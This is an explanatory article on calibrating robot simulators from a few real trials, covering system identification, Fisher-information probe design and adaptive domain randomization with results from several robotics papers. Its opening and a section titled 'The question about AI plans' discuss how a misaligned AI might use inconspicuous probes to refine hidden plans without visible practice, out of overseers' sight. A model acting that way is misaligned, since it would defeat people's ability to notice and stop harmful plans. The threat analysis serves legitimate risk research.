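# Calibrating simulators with a few real-world trials: what system identification can learn from little data

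## Simulators, system identification and the question about AI plans

A simulator is a program that predicts how a real system will respond to actions, given its current state. Engineers build simulators of aircraft, chemical plants and robots because a simulated crash damages nothing and the program usually runs much faster than the real system. A simulator contains numbers, such as a mass or a coefficient of friction, and some of them may be wrong for a particular machine. To calibrate the simulator, an engineer runs the real machine a few times, records what happens and adjusts the numbers until the program reproduces the recording. Control engineers have studied this problem, which they call system identification, since the 1960s, and roboticists now depend on it when they transfer skills from simulation to hardware. The method also bears on a dispute about AI risk, over whether an AI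 with harmful aims could carry out an ambitious plan without a long period of practice that people would notice.

### Parameters and model structure

Suppose someone wants to slide a mug across a kitchen table so that it stops at a chosen spot. A very small simulator of this is the formula d = v² / (2μg), where d is the distance the mug travels, v is its speed as it leaves the hand, g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared) and μ is the coefficient of friction between mug and table. The unknown μ is a parameter, a number in the simulator whose real value may not be known. The formula is the model structure, meaning the equations and causes the simulator contains, whatever values its parameters take.

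One push is enough to determine μ. If the mug leaves the hand at 1 metre per second and stops after 20 centimetres, μ is about 0.26. The formula then gives the right speed for any other distance without another trial. For example, the mug needs a speed of about 1.6 metres per second to travel half a metre.

If a tablecloth covers the far half of the table, the formula fails because it has room for only one friction value, and no single value is right for both wood and cloth. More pushes on the bare half will improve the estimate of μ for wood but not the prediction on cloth. Robot simulators have the same problem. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, if a simulator omits the twisting of a cable or the yielding of a gripper pad under pressure, no setting of its parameters will make up for the omission. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *The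 Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulators also rarely include the drop in battery voltage under load, which makes real motors deliver less force than simulated ones.

The mug's mass cancels out of the formula. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) similarly notes that the mass of an idealised rolling ball has no effect on its motion, whereas the length of a pendulum is crucial to balancing it. So a system may have many unknown properties and still need only a few measurements, provided the task depends on only a few of those properties.

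### The gap between simulation and reality

Roboticists rely on simulators mainly because learning by trial and error takes so many trials. The robot learns a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the robot observes. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish, either on the real robot or in the simulator. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that learning to walk on two legs usually takes tens of millions of interactions. On a real robot, that would take months of continuous operation, with falls, worn parts and a person standing by to reset the machine. A modern simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once.

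But a policy that works in simulation often works less well on the robot, and sometimes fails outright. This loss of performance is the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap and measure it as G = |S − R|, where S is the policy's expected score in simulation and R is its expected score in reality. They reserve the term "reality gap" for its cause, the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment.

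A small mismatch between simulator and reality can cause a large loss in performance. Simulators often underestimate friction, according to Muratore and colleagues, and the resulting motor commands may then be too weak to get the robot moving. A learning algorithm can also settle on behaviour that scores well only because of a flaw in the simulator, and the score then collapses in the real world. But a large mismatch can be harmless if it concerns something the task never touches or if the policy can tolerate it. Aljalbout and colleagues state that an exact copy of the real dynamics is neither achievable nor necessary for successful transfer. How accurate a simulator must be therefore depends on the plan. For example, the one-line mug formula is adequate for sliding a mug across bare wood, even though it would fail as a general model of crockery.

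### Fitting the simulator, or hardening the policy

Bao and colleagues divide the remedies into those that shrink the gap by improving the simulator and those that make the policy robust to the remaining error.

System identification, which belongs to the first family, means estimating a model of a real system from recorded inputs and outputs. The field took shape in control engineering in the 1960s, when engineers in the process industries wanted better models to control their plants. An early paper by Karl Johan Åström and Torsten Bohlin, listed in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), has the phrase "from normal operating records" in its title. In their survey *System Identification*, Åström and Eykhoff (1970) observed that engineers often know a system's equations in principle and lack only particular parameter values. They added that experiments on a working plant often have to run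 during normal production, with disturbances small enough that output hardly suffers.

Their survey builds on Lotfi Zadeh's 1962 definition of identification, which requires a class of models, a class of input signals, and a criterion for deciding when a model is equivalent to the real system. In the kitchen example, the class of models is the sliding formula with every possible value of μ. The input signals are the pushes one is allowed to make, and the criterion might be the squared difference between the predicted and measured stopping distances. Identification is then a search for the model in the class with the smallest error. The tablecloth problem arises because somebody chooses the class before the search begins, and the search can only return a model from that class.

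A single best value leaves out how sure anyone should be of it. The Bayesian version of the method keeps that information. Write ξ for the parameters and D for the recorded trials; then

p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) × p(ξ).

The last term, the prior, expresses what the engineer believed beforehand, perhaps from a manufacturer's datasheet or from physical limits (a mass cannot be negative). The middle term measures how well the simulator reproduces the recording with parameters ξ. Multiplying the two gives, up to a constant, the posterior, which is the probability distribution over parameters given the recording. If two different settings reproduce the recording equally well, the posterior can show both, whereas a single best estimate would leave one out.

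Real-to-sim is a broader term for any use of real data to make a simulator match reality. It includes system identification and tasks such as rebuilding a room's shape and appearance from camera images.

Domain randomization, the best-known way to make a policy robust, trains it across many simulators with randomly varied parameters so that it does well on average. This works when the policy can tolerate the variation or correct itself as it goes. A robot that nudges the mug, watches where it stops and nudges again could learn to manage on almost any table. A robot that gets only one push can't correct itself this way. At 1.6 metres per second, the mug slides about 1.3 metres if μ is 0.1 but only about 20 centimetres if μ is 0.6. Training on varied tables can't produce one speed that suits them all, so someone has to measure the friction on the table being used.

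*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi, 2026) directly compared the two remedies, identification and randomization, using a pendulum. The "real" system was itself a simulation with parameters hidden from the learner, and the experiment varied the number of identification rollouts and the width of the randomization. A few rollouts closed most of the gap. Once any measurements were available, policies did best when trained at the estimated values. Training on a wide range of random values did not replace measuring, even when the range included the true values. The result is clean partly because one pendulum model stood in for another, so the experiment tested the effect of wrong parameters and reveals little about causes missing from the simulator.

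On physical robots, some spread among the simulated models seems worth keeping. Muratore and colleagues describe a three-finger positioning task in which a policy from one carefully identified model transferred to the hardware, but policies from a collection of varied models were more robust to modelling errors. An engineer can easily combine the two remedies by measuring first and then randomizing around the measured values. Adaptive domain randomization uses the real data to set the range.

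### The calibration loop

Together, these pieces form a loop. Someone acts on the real system, records what happens, adjusts the simulator until it matches the record, works out a plan in the simulator, and tries the plan on the real system. If the plan falls short, the record of that attempt can be used to repeat the process. The general recipe that Aljalbout and colleagues offer for robot learning similarly ends by testing the policy in the real environment, adjusting the simulator's parameters based on the result, and retraining.

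*Physical AI* describes an imagined case in which a fleet of robots opens drawers in office kitchens. At one site the pulls keep stalling, even though the approach and the grasp look correct. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation from the robot's logs and a scan of the room. The simulated robot makes the same approach but opens the drawer, which suggests that the simulated drawer is wrong. The engineers then pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a detent (a small catch that holds the drawer shut), both missing from the simulator. They add both to the model, fit the strength of each to the measurements, retrain the policy with some random variation around the fitted values, and test it on drawers not used in the fitting.

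The engineers had to correct the simulator's structure before there was any damping parameter to fit. They could do this quickly, after a few pulls on the handle, because they already knew how drawers are made and recognised the feel of a damper. Someone who had never seen a drawer would have learned much less from the same pulls.

The final test on other drawers should also be included in the count of real trials. Trials used to fit a simulator cannot show that the fit is accurate, so a careful engineer keeps some real trials out of the fit, or runs new ones, to check it. Counts of real trials in the robotics literature need a similar correction. "Zero-shot" transfer usually means that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the target robot, but *Physical AI* points out that real data may still have been used to identify parameters, reconstruct scenes or choose which version of the policy to deploy.

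### Probes and task attempts

This loop uses two kinds of real trials. The purpose of a probe is to learn about the system, and it need not attempt the final task. A task attempt tests the plan itself.

*AdaDexTrack* (2026), a paper on robot hands that reproduce recorded manipulations of objects, gives a good example of a probe. The researchers commanded each joint of the arm and hand to follow a family of sine waves and recorded how it actually moved. They then replayed the same commands in simulation and adjusted each joint's stiffness and damping until the simulated motion matched the recorded one. The hand did not need to hold anything, and an observer could not have worked out from its movements which objects it would later handle, or how.

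A probe cannot fail at the task because it does not attempt it. Suppose the aim is to stop the mug at the very edge of the table. A gentle push of 20 centimetres in the middle of the table measures the friction without risking any damage, while the long push towards the edge can break the mug. A probe can still be too noisy to interpret, or it can exercise the wrong part of the system, as a push on bare wood does when there is cloth further along. Usually this leads to another probe or a bad surprise later.

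Only a task attempt shows other people the plan. Someone who watches the short push sees a person moving a mug. They may wonder why, and a long series of identical pushes would look odd, but they can't tell that the plan involves the table's edge. Some probes are also inconspicuous trials, meaning that onlookers would not notice them or would take them for ordinary activity, but others are strange enough to attract attention.

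One run can be both a task attempt and a probe. In the drawer example, the stalled pulls were task attempts, and the engineers used their logs to decide where to look. The pulls with the force sensor were probes, though they would have looked much the same to an observer. Many robotics methods take their calibration data from real runs of the policy they are trying to improve. Success after five such runs is good evidence that a little data can be enough, but weaker evidence that the data could have come from something other than the task.

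### The question about AI plans

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. Some optimists, including Nikita Sokolsky in *Contra EY* (2022), expect such an AI to need a lot of real-world trial and error before any plan that depends on new technology could work. Sokolsky was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI to strike without warning. If the optimists are right, people would have some protection even without understanding the AI, because its practice would be long and visible, its early attempts would fail in public, and there would be time to step in. That protection would be weaker if a few unremarkable trials could calibrate the AI's simulations. The failures would then happen inside a computer, and the first attempt at the task that anyone saw might be the one that succeeded.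 The question is how far a few such trials can replace practice at the task, and for what kinds of plan.

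## How much one well-chosen trial can reveal

How much practice a plan needs depends on how much each real trial reveals. Suppose a player shoves a puck along a long, smooth table. It leaves the hand at 2 metres per second and slides 1.02 metres, so the sliding formula, d = v² / (2μg), gives a friction coefficient μ of 0.2. If the distance measurement could be wrong by 2 centimetres, or about 2%, the estimate of μ could also be wrong by about 2%, because μ is inversely proportional to d.

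The player now wants the puck to stop on a mark 3 metres away, three times as far as the trial shove sent it. With μ = 0.2, estimated from that one shove, the formula gives a launch speed of 3.43 metres per second. If the true friction differs from the estimate by 2%, the puck stops about 6 centimetres from the mark.

The speed measurement can be wrong too. A gauge that reads 1% too high makes the estimate of μ about 2% too high. But if the player uses the same gauge for the long shot, the puck leaves the hand slightly slower than the gauge reads, and the two errors cancel. The shot is then still right even though the simulator's μ is wrong, whereas with a different gauge it would miss.

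The puck is an easy case because the formula accounts for everything that matters, only one number in it is unknown, and that number has a large effect on something easy to measure. A walking robot may have fifty unknown numbers, some of which barely affect its motion. Engineers compare possible trials on such a robot using a quantity from statistics.

### Fisher information and excitation

Fisher information measures how sharply the data from a given trial would distinguish nearby parameter values. For the puck, with a measuring error of standard deviation σ, it is

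I(μ) = (∂d/∂μ)² / σ² = (d/μ)² / σ².

The derivative ∂d/∂μ, called the sensitivity, measures how far the stopping point moves when μ changes slightly. For the 2-metre-per-second shove it is about 5.1 metres per unit of μ (ignoring the sign), so a change of 0.01 in μ moves the stopping point by about 5 centimetres. That is more than the measuring error, so the player would probably notice it.

By the Cramér-Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) is at least 1/I. For the puck, the standard deviation of such an estimate is at least σμ/d, or about 0.004, the same 2% as before.

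Repeating a trial n times multiplies the information by n, but reduces the error only by a factor of the square root of n. Sixteen identical shoves would cut the 2% error to 0.5%. A single shove at 4 metres per second would do the same, because the puck would slide four times as far and the 2-centimetre error would be a quarter as large relative to that distance. Engineers use the term excitation for how strongly an input makes the system respond in ways that depend on the unknown parameters. Informative trials tend to be vigorous because weak inputs may provide too little excitation. For example, a hundred pushes too weak to move the puck would reveal almost nothing about sliding friction.

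When there are several parameters, the information becomes a matrix. Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, define it for a robot as

I(ξ) = E[ ∇log p(τ | ξ) · ∇log p(τ | ξ)ᵀ ],

where ξ is the list of parameters, τ is the recording of one trial, and the gradient ∇ shows how the probability of that recording changes with each parameter. If the simulator predicts each next state up to random noise of variance σ², the formula simplifies to

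I(ξ) = (1/σ²) · E[ Σ ∇f · ∇fᵀ ],

where f is the predicted next state and the sum runs over the time steps of the trial. Each time step adds its own term. A shove of the puck yields one number, but a 40-second run of a walking robot may contain 2,000 time steps, each with readings from many joints. That is how one trial can be enough to estimate dozens of parameters.

The bound is a lower limit, and standard estimation methods are guaranteed to reach it only as the amount of data grows. It concerns only nearby parameter values, so it doesn't show whether a very different setting would fit the recording just as well. It also assumes that the simulator is correct apart from its parameter values and some random noise.

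### Parameters that imitate each other

Pushing a box slowly across a floor takes a force of μmg, the friction coefficient times the weight. A 2-kilogram box with μ = 0.5 takes 9.8 newtons, and so does a 4-kilogram box with μ = 0.25. Someone who records only the force of slow pushes can never tell these boxes apart, no matter how many pushes they make or how accurate their force sensor is.

The mass here is structurally non-identifiable, which means that adjusting the other parameters can completely compensate for a change in it. *Parameter inference for stochastic reaction models of ion channel gating*, a study of electrical currents in cells, defines the term this way. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the data could determine it in principle but are too few or too noisy to do so with useful precision. *Structural and practical identifiability of contrast transport models for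 DCE-MRI*, a paper on medical scans, explains that a structurally non-identifiable parameter has no unique estimate in practice, but that structural identifiability guarantees a unique estimate only with perfect, noiseless data.

More or better data can resolve practical non-identifiability, but structural non-identifiability requires a different experiment or measurement. Lifting the box gives its weight directly. Accelerating it also works, because the pushing force is then μmg + ma, and comparing the forces at two known accelerations separates m from μ.

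In *Nudge Before You Push*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot nudge a box in its path with a fingertip sensor to decide whether the box was light enough to push aside. In simulation, with boxes of 0.5 to 15 kilograms, they calculated that an ideal estimator with an exact reading of the resistance would still misjudge the mass by 0.64 kilograms on average, because it would not know the friction. Their trained model, using two nudges and a camera, was wrong by 0.65 kilograms, so a more precise force reading would have helped little.

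A second contact with the box helped more when it was on an adjacent side than when it was on the same side. The adjacent contact cut the average mass error from 0.72 to 0.64 kilograms and raised the model's accuracy in locating the centre of mass across the box (in the low, middle or high third) from 70% to 76%. A second contact on the same side brought no such gain in locating the centre of mass.

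On the physical robot, a nudge took a median of 2.6 seconds, including the approach and retreat. Li and colleagues tested a simple force threshold on two identical-looking boxes of 1.47 and 5.30 kilograms, and the robot correctly accepted or rejected the box in 15 of 20 trials. It accepted the heavy box twice on plastic sheeting and rejected the light one three times on carpet, where friction was higher, as one would expect if it confused friction with mass. A separate threshold for each floor would have got 19 of the 20 right, but those thresholds were fitted to the same trials.

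Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, give an example of the practical kind. A force pushes an object whose motion depends on its mass and on damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Under a long, steady push, a heavier object with less damping moves in nearly the same way as a lighter object with more. In a simplified version of the system, they show that an error in the damping estimate feeds into the other parameter's estimate, multiplied by

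Σ u·ẋ / Σ u²,

where u is the push and ẋ the speed at each moment. A steady push in one direction makes this ratio large because u and ẋ stay positive together. Alternating between strong and weak pushes makes it small. Some moments then depend mainly on the force and others mainly on the damping.

They simulated both kinds of push and fitted the parameters to each recording. Both fits were almost perfect, with errors close to the noise. But the parameters from the steady push were badly wrong, and they predicted a new motion much worse than those from the alternating push did. A simulator that reproduces its own calibration data may therefore still be poorly calibrated, which is another reason to check it on a trial not used in the fit.

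### Designing the probe

An engineer can choose a good probe before touching the real machine. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. The engineer specifies the probes the machine could perform, such as all the sequences of walking commands that it can follow.
2. The simulator runs one candidate probe using a guess at the parameters, then runs it again with each parameter changed slightly. The differences between the runs are the sensitivities.
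3. The engineer combines the sensitivities into the Fisher information matrix and inverts it. Each diagonal entry of the inverse is a lower bound on the variance of one parameter's estimate.
4. The sum of those entries, the trace of the inverse, is the probe's score, and a lower score is better.
5. A search program repeats this for many candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score.

Statisticians call the result an A-optimal design. All the trial and error involved in finding it takes place in simulation.

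The inversion matters because it penalises probes that confuse one parameter with another. Suppose there are two parameters, scaled so that their errors are comparable, and two possible probes with these information matrices:

A = [100, 95; 95, 100]  B = [50, 0; 0, 50]

Probe B is about five times better than probe A as measured by the trace of the inverse, which is 0.04 for B and 0.205 for A (lower is better). Probe A seems to carry twice as much information about each parameter, but its off-diagonal entries are nearly as large as its diagonal ones, so the two parameters affect the motion in nearly the same way. The eigenvalues of A, which measure information about particular combinations of the parameters, are 195 and 5, so probe A would determine the sum of the two parameters very precisely and their difference poorly.

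This procedure is circular, because the information a probe provides depends on the true parameters, which the probe is meant to estimate. For the puck this hardly matters, since a faster shove is more informative whatever μ is. The player needs only a rough guess of μ, to avoid shoving the puck off the table. At 4 metres per second, it would slide about 4 metres if μ were 0.2 but 8 metres if μ were 0.1.

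For robots, Memmel and colleagues deal with the circularity by averaging the score over a range of plausible parameters:

π* = arg min E[ tr( I(ξ, π)⁻¹ ) ],

where π is the policy that carries out the probe and the average is over values of ξ drawn from a prior. They argue that a rough idea of the parameters is usually enough, because exploring is easier than performing the task. To hit a ball of unknown mass to a chosen spot, a robot must get the force right. To learn the mass, it only has to hit the ball somewhere.

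Other methods start from a single estimate of the parameters. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) first collect some ordinary data, fit the parameters roughly, and design the next trial as if those rough values were true. This requires an extra round of real data but focuses the design on the likely values.

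### One episode on a robot arm

ASID, the method of Memmel and colleagues, allows one exploratory episode on the real system. The robot learns an exploration policy in simulation by minimising the averaged score above, then runs it once in reality. Fitting and planning in simulation then proceed as usual, and the robot gets no real-world practice at the task itself.

In one of the two real tasks, a robot arm had a single attempt to balance a rod on a narrow perch. The rod's weight was unevenly distributed, so the arm had to work out where to grip it. In simulation, the exploration policy learned to push the rod near both ends, rotating it one way and then the other. These pushes looked nothing like balancing, but how the rod turned depended on where its weight lay.

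Using ASID, the arm balanced the real rod in 6 of 9 attempts. A policy trained by domain randomization, with no measurement of the rod, failed in all 9. ASID's successes were 2 of 3 attempts with the weight towards the left, 3 of 3 with it towards the right, and 1 of 3 with it near the middle. Memmel and colleagues report that a centre of mass close to the middle made the identification ambiguous. So the same exploration policy could be more informative for one rod than for another, even though they had trained it across the whole range.

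The second task was a small version of shuffleboard, in which the arm had to shoot a puck along a slippery board into a target zone. After exploring, ASID hit the zone in 7 of 10 shots, compared with 3 of 10 for domain randomization. ASID hit the near zone in 4 of 5 shots and the far zone in 3 of 5, while domain randomization hit them in 2 of 5 and 1 of 5.

The samples are small. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one in shuffleboard would occur by chance in roughly one experiment out of six. For the rod, the chance is below 1%, so the rod result is stronger evidence. It was also expected, because the arm had only one attempt, like the robot that had one push at the mug.

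The real trials only compared measuring with not measuring, so Memmel and colleagues used simulation to test whether the choice of probe mattered, with a second simulator standing in for reality. After random exploration, the placed rod tilted by 4 to 15 degrees on average, depending on where its weight lay, but after designed exploration it tilted by less than 1 degree. In another simulated task, the robot had to hit a golf ball to a goal despite unknown friction, and designed exploration raised the success rate from about 11% to 28%.

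One simulated table had three surfaces, representing grass, sand and gravel. The designed policy learned to knock the ball onto all three, while an earlier exploration method left the ball close to where it started. The Fisher score led the designed policy to do this automatically, because the simulator had a separate friction value for each surface and the ball had to reach a surface to reveal its friction.

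Memmel and colleagues assume that the simulator would match the real dynamics if its parameters had the right values. That is a reasonable approximation for a rigid rod on a table. It was less accurate for the shuffleboard, where each shot moved the wax and slightly changed the friction.

### Forty seconds of walking

Sobanbabu and colleagues applied the same idea to a four-legged robot in a method called SPI-Active. They attached a 4.7-kilogram payload, about a third of the robot's weight, low on the rear of its body. The parameters they set out to estimate included the body's mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia, and how much force the motors lost when working hard.

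In the first stage, the robot performed movements the researchers had chosen by judgement, and a program fitted the parameters to the recordings. In the second stage, the researchers used the Fisher score to choose a sequence of commands, such as speeds, body tilts and gaits, for an existing walking policy. Designing commands rather than raw motor signals kept the robot's movements within what the policy could handle, and the score included a penalty for falling. The appendix describes a designed run of about 40 seconds. Sobanbabu and colleagues don't give a duration for the first-stage data, so the total is at least that long.

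They then trained policies for four tasks in the calibrated simulator and ran them on the robot without further tuning. The table shows the resulting errors, scaled so that the default robot model with the payload added has an error of 1.00.

| Simulator used for training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following a speed command | Following a tilt command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model with payload | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
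| Same model, wider randomization | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Calibrated, first stage only | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Calibrated, both stages | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Wider randomization made results worse on three of the four tasks. This finding, from a physical robot, agrees with Rizvi's pendulum experiment. The first stage alone removed much of the error in both jumps but barely helped with tilting. Sobanbabu and colleagues say this is probably because the hand-picked movements had not excited the parameters that govern tilt. The designed run reduced the error in every task.

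Some of that gain could have come from having more data. To check, the researchers replaced the designed commands with random ones in the second stage and compared the results on the forward jump. The designed commands gave the smallest error, 3.6 centimetres in the length of the jump. In predicting a separate minute of movement under manual control, the calibrated model's position errors were about a third lower than the default model's. A rival method that fitted the parameters by following gradients through the simulator achieved almost no improvement on this test.

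Some of the fitted parameters were wrong. The program estimated that the body had become 2.44 kilograms heavier, about half the true payload. It put one of the rotational inertias at roughly sixteen times its default value, more than the payload could plausibly explain. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect that the robot had not moved enough in pitch and roll to separate these parameters. As with the faulty speed gauge, errors in different places seem to have compensated for each other during the movements that mattered. The fitted parameters are good enough for jumping, but they would be a poor basis for a task that depends on the payload's weight in some other way, such as deciding whether a shelf can hold the robot.

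The researchers also tried the first stage alone on a humanoid robot, where it cut speed-tracking error by 13%. They say the robot's complexity and the safety risk make it hard to run trials designed to be informative.

### Choosing the trial on which the models disagree

Choosing trials by Fisher information requires a list of parameters. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that chose its trials differently and whose program started without a description of its body. Earlier machines had recovered from damage by trying movements until one worked. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not risk hundreds of thousands of such trials because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

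The program kept 15 candidate models of the robot, each with a different arrangement of eight limbs. After every movement, it revised the candidates to fit the readings from the robot's tilt sensors. It then searched for a movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most, so that the result would count against some of them, and the robot performed that movement next. After 16 movements, the program used the best model to work out a way for the robot to walk.

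This method can compare models that differ in structure, and it needs no derivatives. But the program could only choose from a large set of structures its designers had allowed, all of them flat layouts of eight limbs.

Sixteen movements were often too few for the program to find the correct arrangement. It succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that chose movements at random. For the walking tests, the researchers took the model from the run whose candidates agreed most closely. They could do this without knowing the right answer, but it means the model came from the best of 30 runs by that measure. Using gaits worked out on that model, the robot consistently moved forward without practising, though not always as far as predicted.

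The researchers then removed part of one leg. The program kept the arrangement it had already found and used 16 more movements to re-estimate the lengths of the limbs. The damaged leg was now 9.7 centimetres long, and the program's estimate was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres when the movements were random. The robot did better when it already had most of the model and only had to find what had changed.

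### How much the design adds

Work published in 2026 has refined the choice of trial, with mixed results. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a trial usually reveals a lot about a few combinations of parameters and very little about the rest. Its method, QOED, uses the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix to find the parameters that the data can determine. It then looks for movements that are informative about those parameters, after subtracting whatever the others could explain. For a simulated humanoid with 119 physical parameters, QOED selected 16, and errors in those accounted for 53% of the error in predicting the robot's motion.

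In a real-world test, a robot arm had to estimate the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, pick out the one with the most friction, and balance the stack. A 2-centimetre error in the centre of mass was enough to topple the stack. QOED succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 17% for a version that ignored the influence of the discarded parameters and 8% for one that targeted information about all the parameters at once. A version that used the full QOED score but replaced the learned physics model with a conventional one succeeded 42% of the time, so the learned model mattered as well as the choice of probe.

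The gap between 8% and 89% overstates what QOED adds to earlier methods. The 8% version maximised the plain sum of the information, which ignores whether different parameters have similar effects on the data. Probe A in the example above would score higher than probe B on that measure. ASID and SPI-Active already avoid this mistake by minimising the trace of the inverse of the information matrix.

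Shin and colleagues nevertheless object to the trace of the inverse, because it mixes the amount of information with the separation of the parameters. If a more violent version of probe A multiplied all its entries by six, its score would fall to 0.034, beating probe B, even though the two parameters would be as entangled as before. The better score would be justified if random noise were the only source of error, but real simulators have other faults, and when two parameters are entangled, the fitting program can compensate for such a fault by shifting both of them a long way.

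The paper's own method, IDTD, scores each parameter by the share of its information that the other parameters cannot account for. In probe A, only 9.75 of each parameter's 100 units of information would remain. The method also divides a ten-second run into five segments, so different segments can focus on different parameters.

Shin and colleagues compared the methods in simulation by their average parameter error, as a percentage of the range searched. On a four-legged robot with 50 unknown parameters, the error was 7.3% for IDTD, 10.3% for SPI-Active and 11.2% for a simple routine in which the robot moved in each direction for a set time. On a humanoid with 68 parameters, the errors were 1.3%, 3.7% and 10.5%. On a small quadrotor, an older criterion beat all three. QOED came second on the humanoid, but its error on the four-legged robot was 36.7%, more than three times that of the simple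 routine, so a method for designing trials can evidently do worse than no design if its assumptions fit the machine poorly.

In the same experiments, Shin and colleagues retrained the four-legged robot's policy in each calibrated simulator and tested it on the simulated target. Without calibration, the robot fell in 22% of runs. Calibration with the simple routine reduced this to 2.6%, SPI-Active to 1.8%, and IDTD to 0.7%. The designed probes reduced falls further than the simple routine did, but the great majority of the improvement came from calibrating at all.

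Results on a physical humanoid were similar. The researchers estimated 60 motor and joint parameters using only the robot's own sensors, then tested the simulator on movements kept out of the fit. IDTD reduced the prediction error by 14.4% and SPI-Active by 10.0%. The simple routine of moving in each direction reduced it by 11.9%, more than four-fifths of IDTD's improvement. These gains are modest, and Shin and colleagues report that they led to only limited improvements in controlling the robot, possibly because too few of the parameters could be identified from the onboard sensors' data.

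## Fitting a range of simulators: adaptive domain randomization

After a few real trials, an engineer usually has good estimates of some simulator parameters and poor estimates of others. The simplest way to plan is to treat the best estimates as the truth. The engineer can instead plan for all the simulators that are plausible given the data, but must then decide how wide a range to consider. Since about 2018, roboticists have developed several algorithms for adaptive domain randomization, which uses real data to set this range.

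### The risk of trusting one estimate

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give a small example of how a good estimate can produce a bad plan. A controller has to keep a drifting system close to a target. The system's distance from the target, x, changes at each step according to

x′ = a·x + u + noise,

where x′ is the next distance and u is the controller's correction. The true value of a is 1.05, so an uncorrected deviation grows by 5% per step. The controller always applies u = k·x, and deviations die away only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. Corrections are expensive in this example, so the best controller corrects gently.

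Suppose the data give an estimate of 1.01 for a. The best controller for that value has k = −0.0424. On the real system, deviations then grow by about 0.8% per step and double roughly every 90 steps. An equal error in the other direction, giving an estimate of 1.09, would do little harm. The controller would correct too strongly, and its long-run cost would be about 21% above the minimum. Similarly, most people catching a train leave earlier than their best guess of the journey time requires, because missing the train by a minute is worse than waiting ten minutes for it.

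Planning with a single estimate also makes plans look better than they are, because flaws in the simulator often inflate the score of the highest-scoring plan. In their review, Muratore and colleagues report that this bias is always optimistic and that, on average, it shrinks as training uses more simulators. A plan that has to work in many simulators gains less from the errors of any one of them.

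The effect can be severe on real machines. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, taught a machine to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it by rotating the arm that held it. Policies trained with masses and lengths fixed at their nominal values, from data sheets and design files, solved the task very well in simulation but failed completely on the machine. The researchers' adaptive method later settled on average values that differed from the nominal ones by only about 2 to 5%. They think these small differences together changed the motion enough to make those policies fail.

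### Why a very wide range also fails

An engineer could try to avoid this by training on a range so wide that it almost certainly includes the real system, but too wide a range can prevent the policy from learning the task. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while varying the cabinet's sideways position. When the position varied with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the arm learned to open the drawer. At 10 centimetres, it learned only to reach the handle, which earned most of the available reward. They call such policies conservative.

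A wide range may include cases that have no solution. In another of their tasks, the robot had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. When the researchers varied the sizes widely, many simulated pegs were too large for the hole and many ropes too short to reach it. Training on these cases can't teach the robot anything about the solvable ones.

As with the mug on the kitchen table, a wide range does the most harm when the policy can't correct its mistakes. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, trained a simulated arm on two tasks with friction coefficients ranging from 0.1 to 1.0. In the first, the arm could reach the whole table and keep pushing an object until it arrived at the target, and the wide range worked very well. In the second, the arm had only one chance to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and the same range worked very poorly.

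### SimOpt: moving the range towards reality

SimOpt, the method that Chebotar and colleagues introduced, starts with a modest range and uses real runs to move it. An earlier method, EPOpt, had also adapted a collection of simulators to data, but its developers tested it only in simulation. SimOpt works as follows:

1. The engineer describes the range as a Gaussian distribution over the parameters, with a mean and a covariance matrix (which records each parameter's spread and how the parameters vary together).
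2. The robot learns a policy in simulators drawn from this distribution.
3. The real robot runs the policy a few times while sensors record what happens.
4. A program runs the same policy in thousands of simulators drawn from the distribution, and measures how far each simulated recording is from the real one.
5. The program shifts the Gaussian towards the parameters that gave close matches, and the process returns to step 2.

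The shift in step 5 solves the problem

minimise E[ D(ξ) ] over p′, subject to KL(p′ ‖ p) ≤ ε,

where p is the old distribution, p′ is the new one, D(ξ) is the mismatch between the recordings when the simulator has parameters ξ, and the average is over values of ξ drawn from p′. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a single parameter whose spread stays the same, it equals the square of the shift in the mean divided by twice the variance. The limit of 1.0 that the researchers used for the peg would therefore allow the mean to move by up to 1.4 standard deviations in one update.

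The limit exists because the policy learned its behaviour on the old range. In a simulator far outside that range, it might act senselessly, and the comparison with the real recording would then provide little information about the parameters.

For the peg task, the simulator had 35 uncertain parameters, covering the robot's joints, the rope, the peg and the box with the hole. The researchers tracked only the joint angles and the peg's position, so they did not have to measure how the rope bent. Each round of training took about seven minutes on 64 graphics processors and was followed by three runs on the real robot. In the first round, the robot missed the hole. In the second, it came much closer but could not insert the peg because it had to enter at a slight angle. After the second update, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

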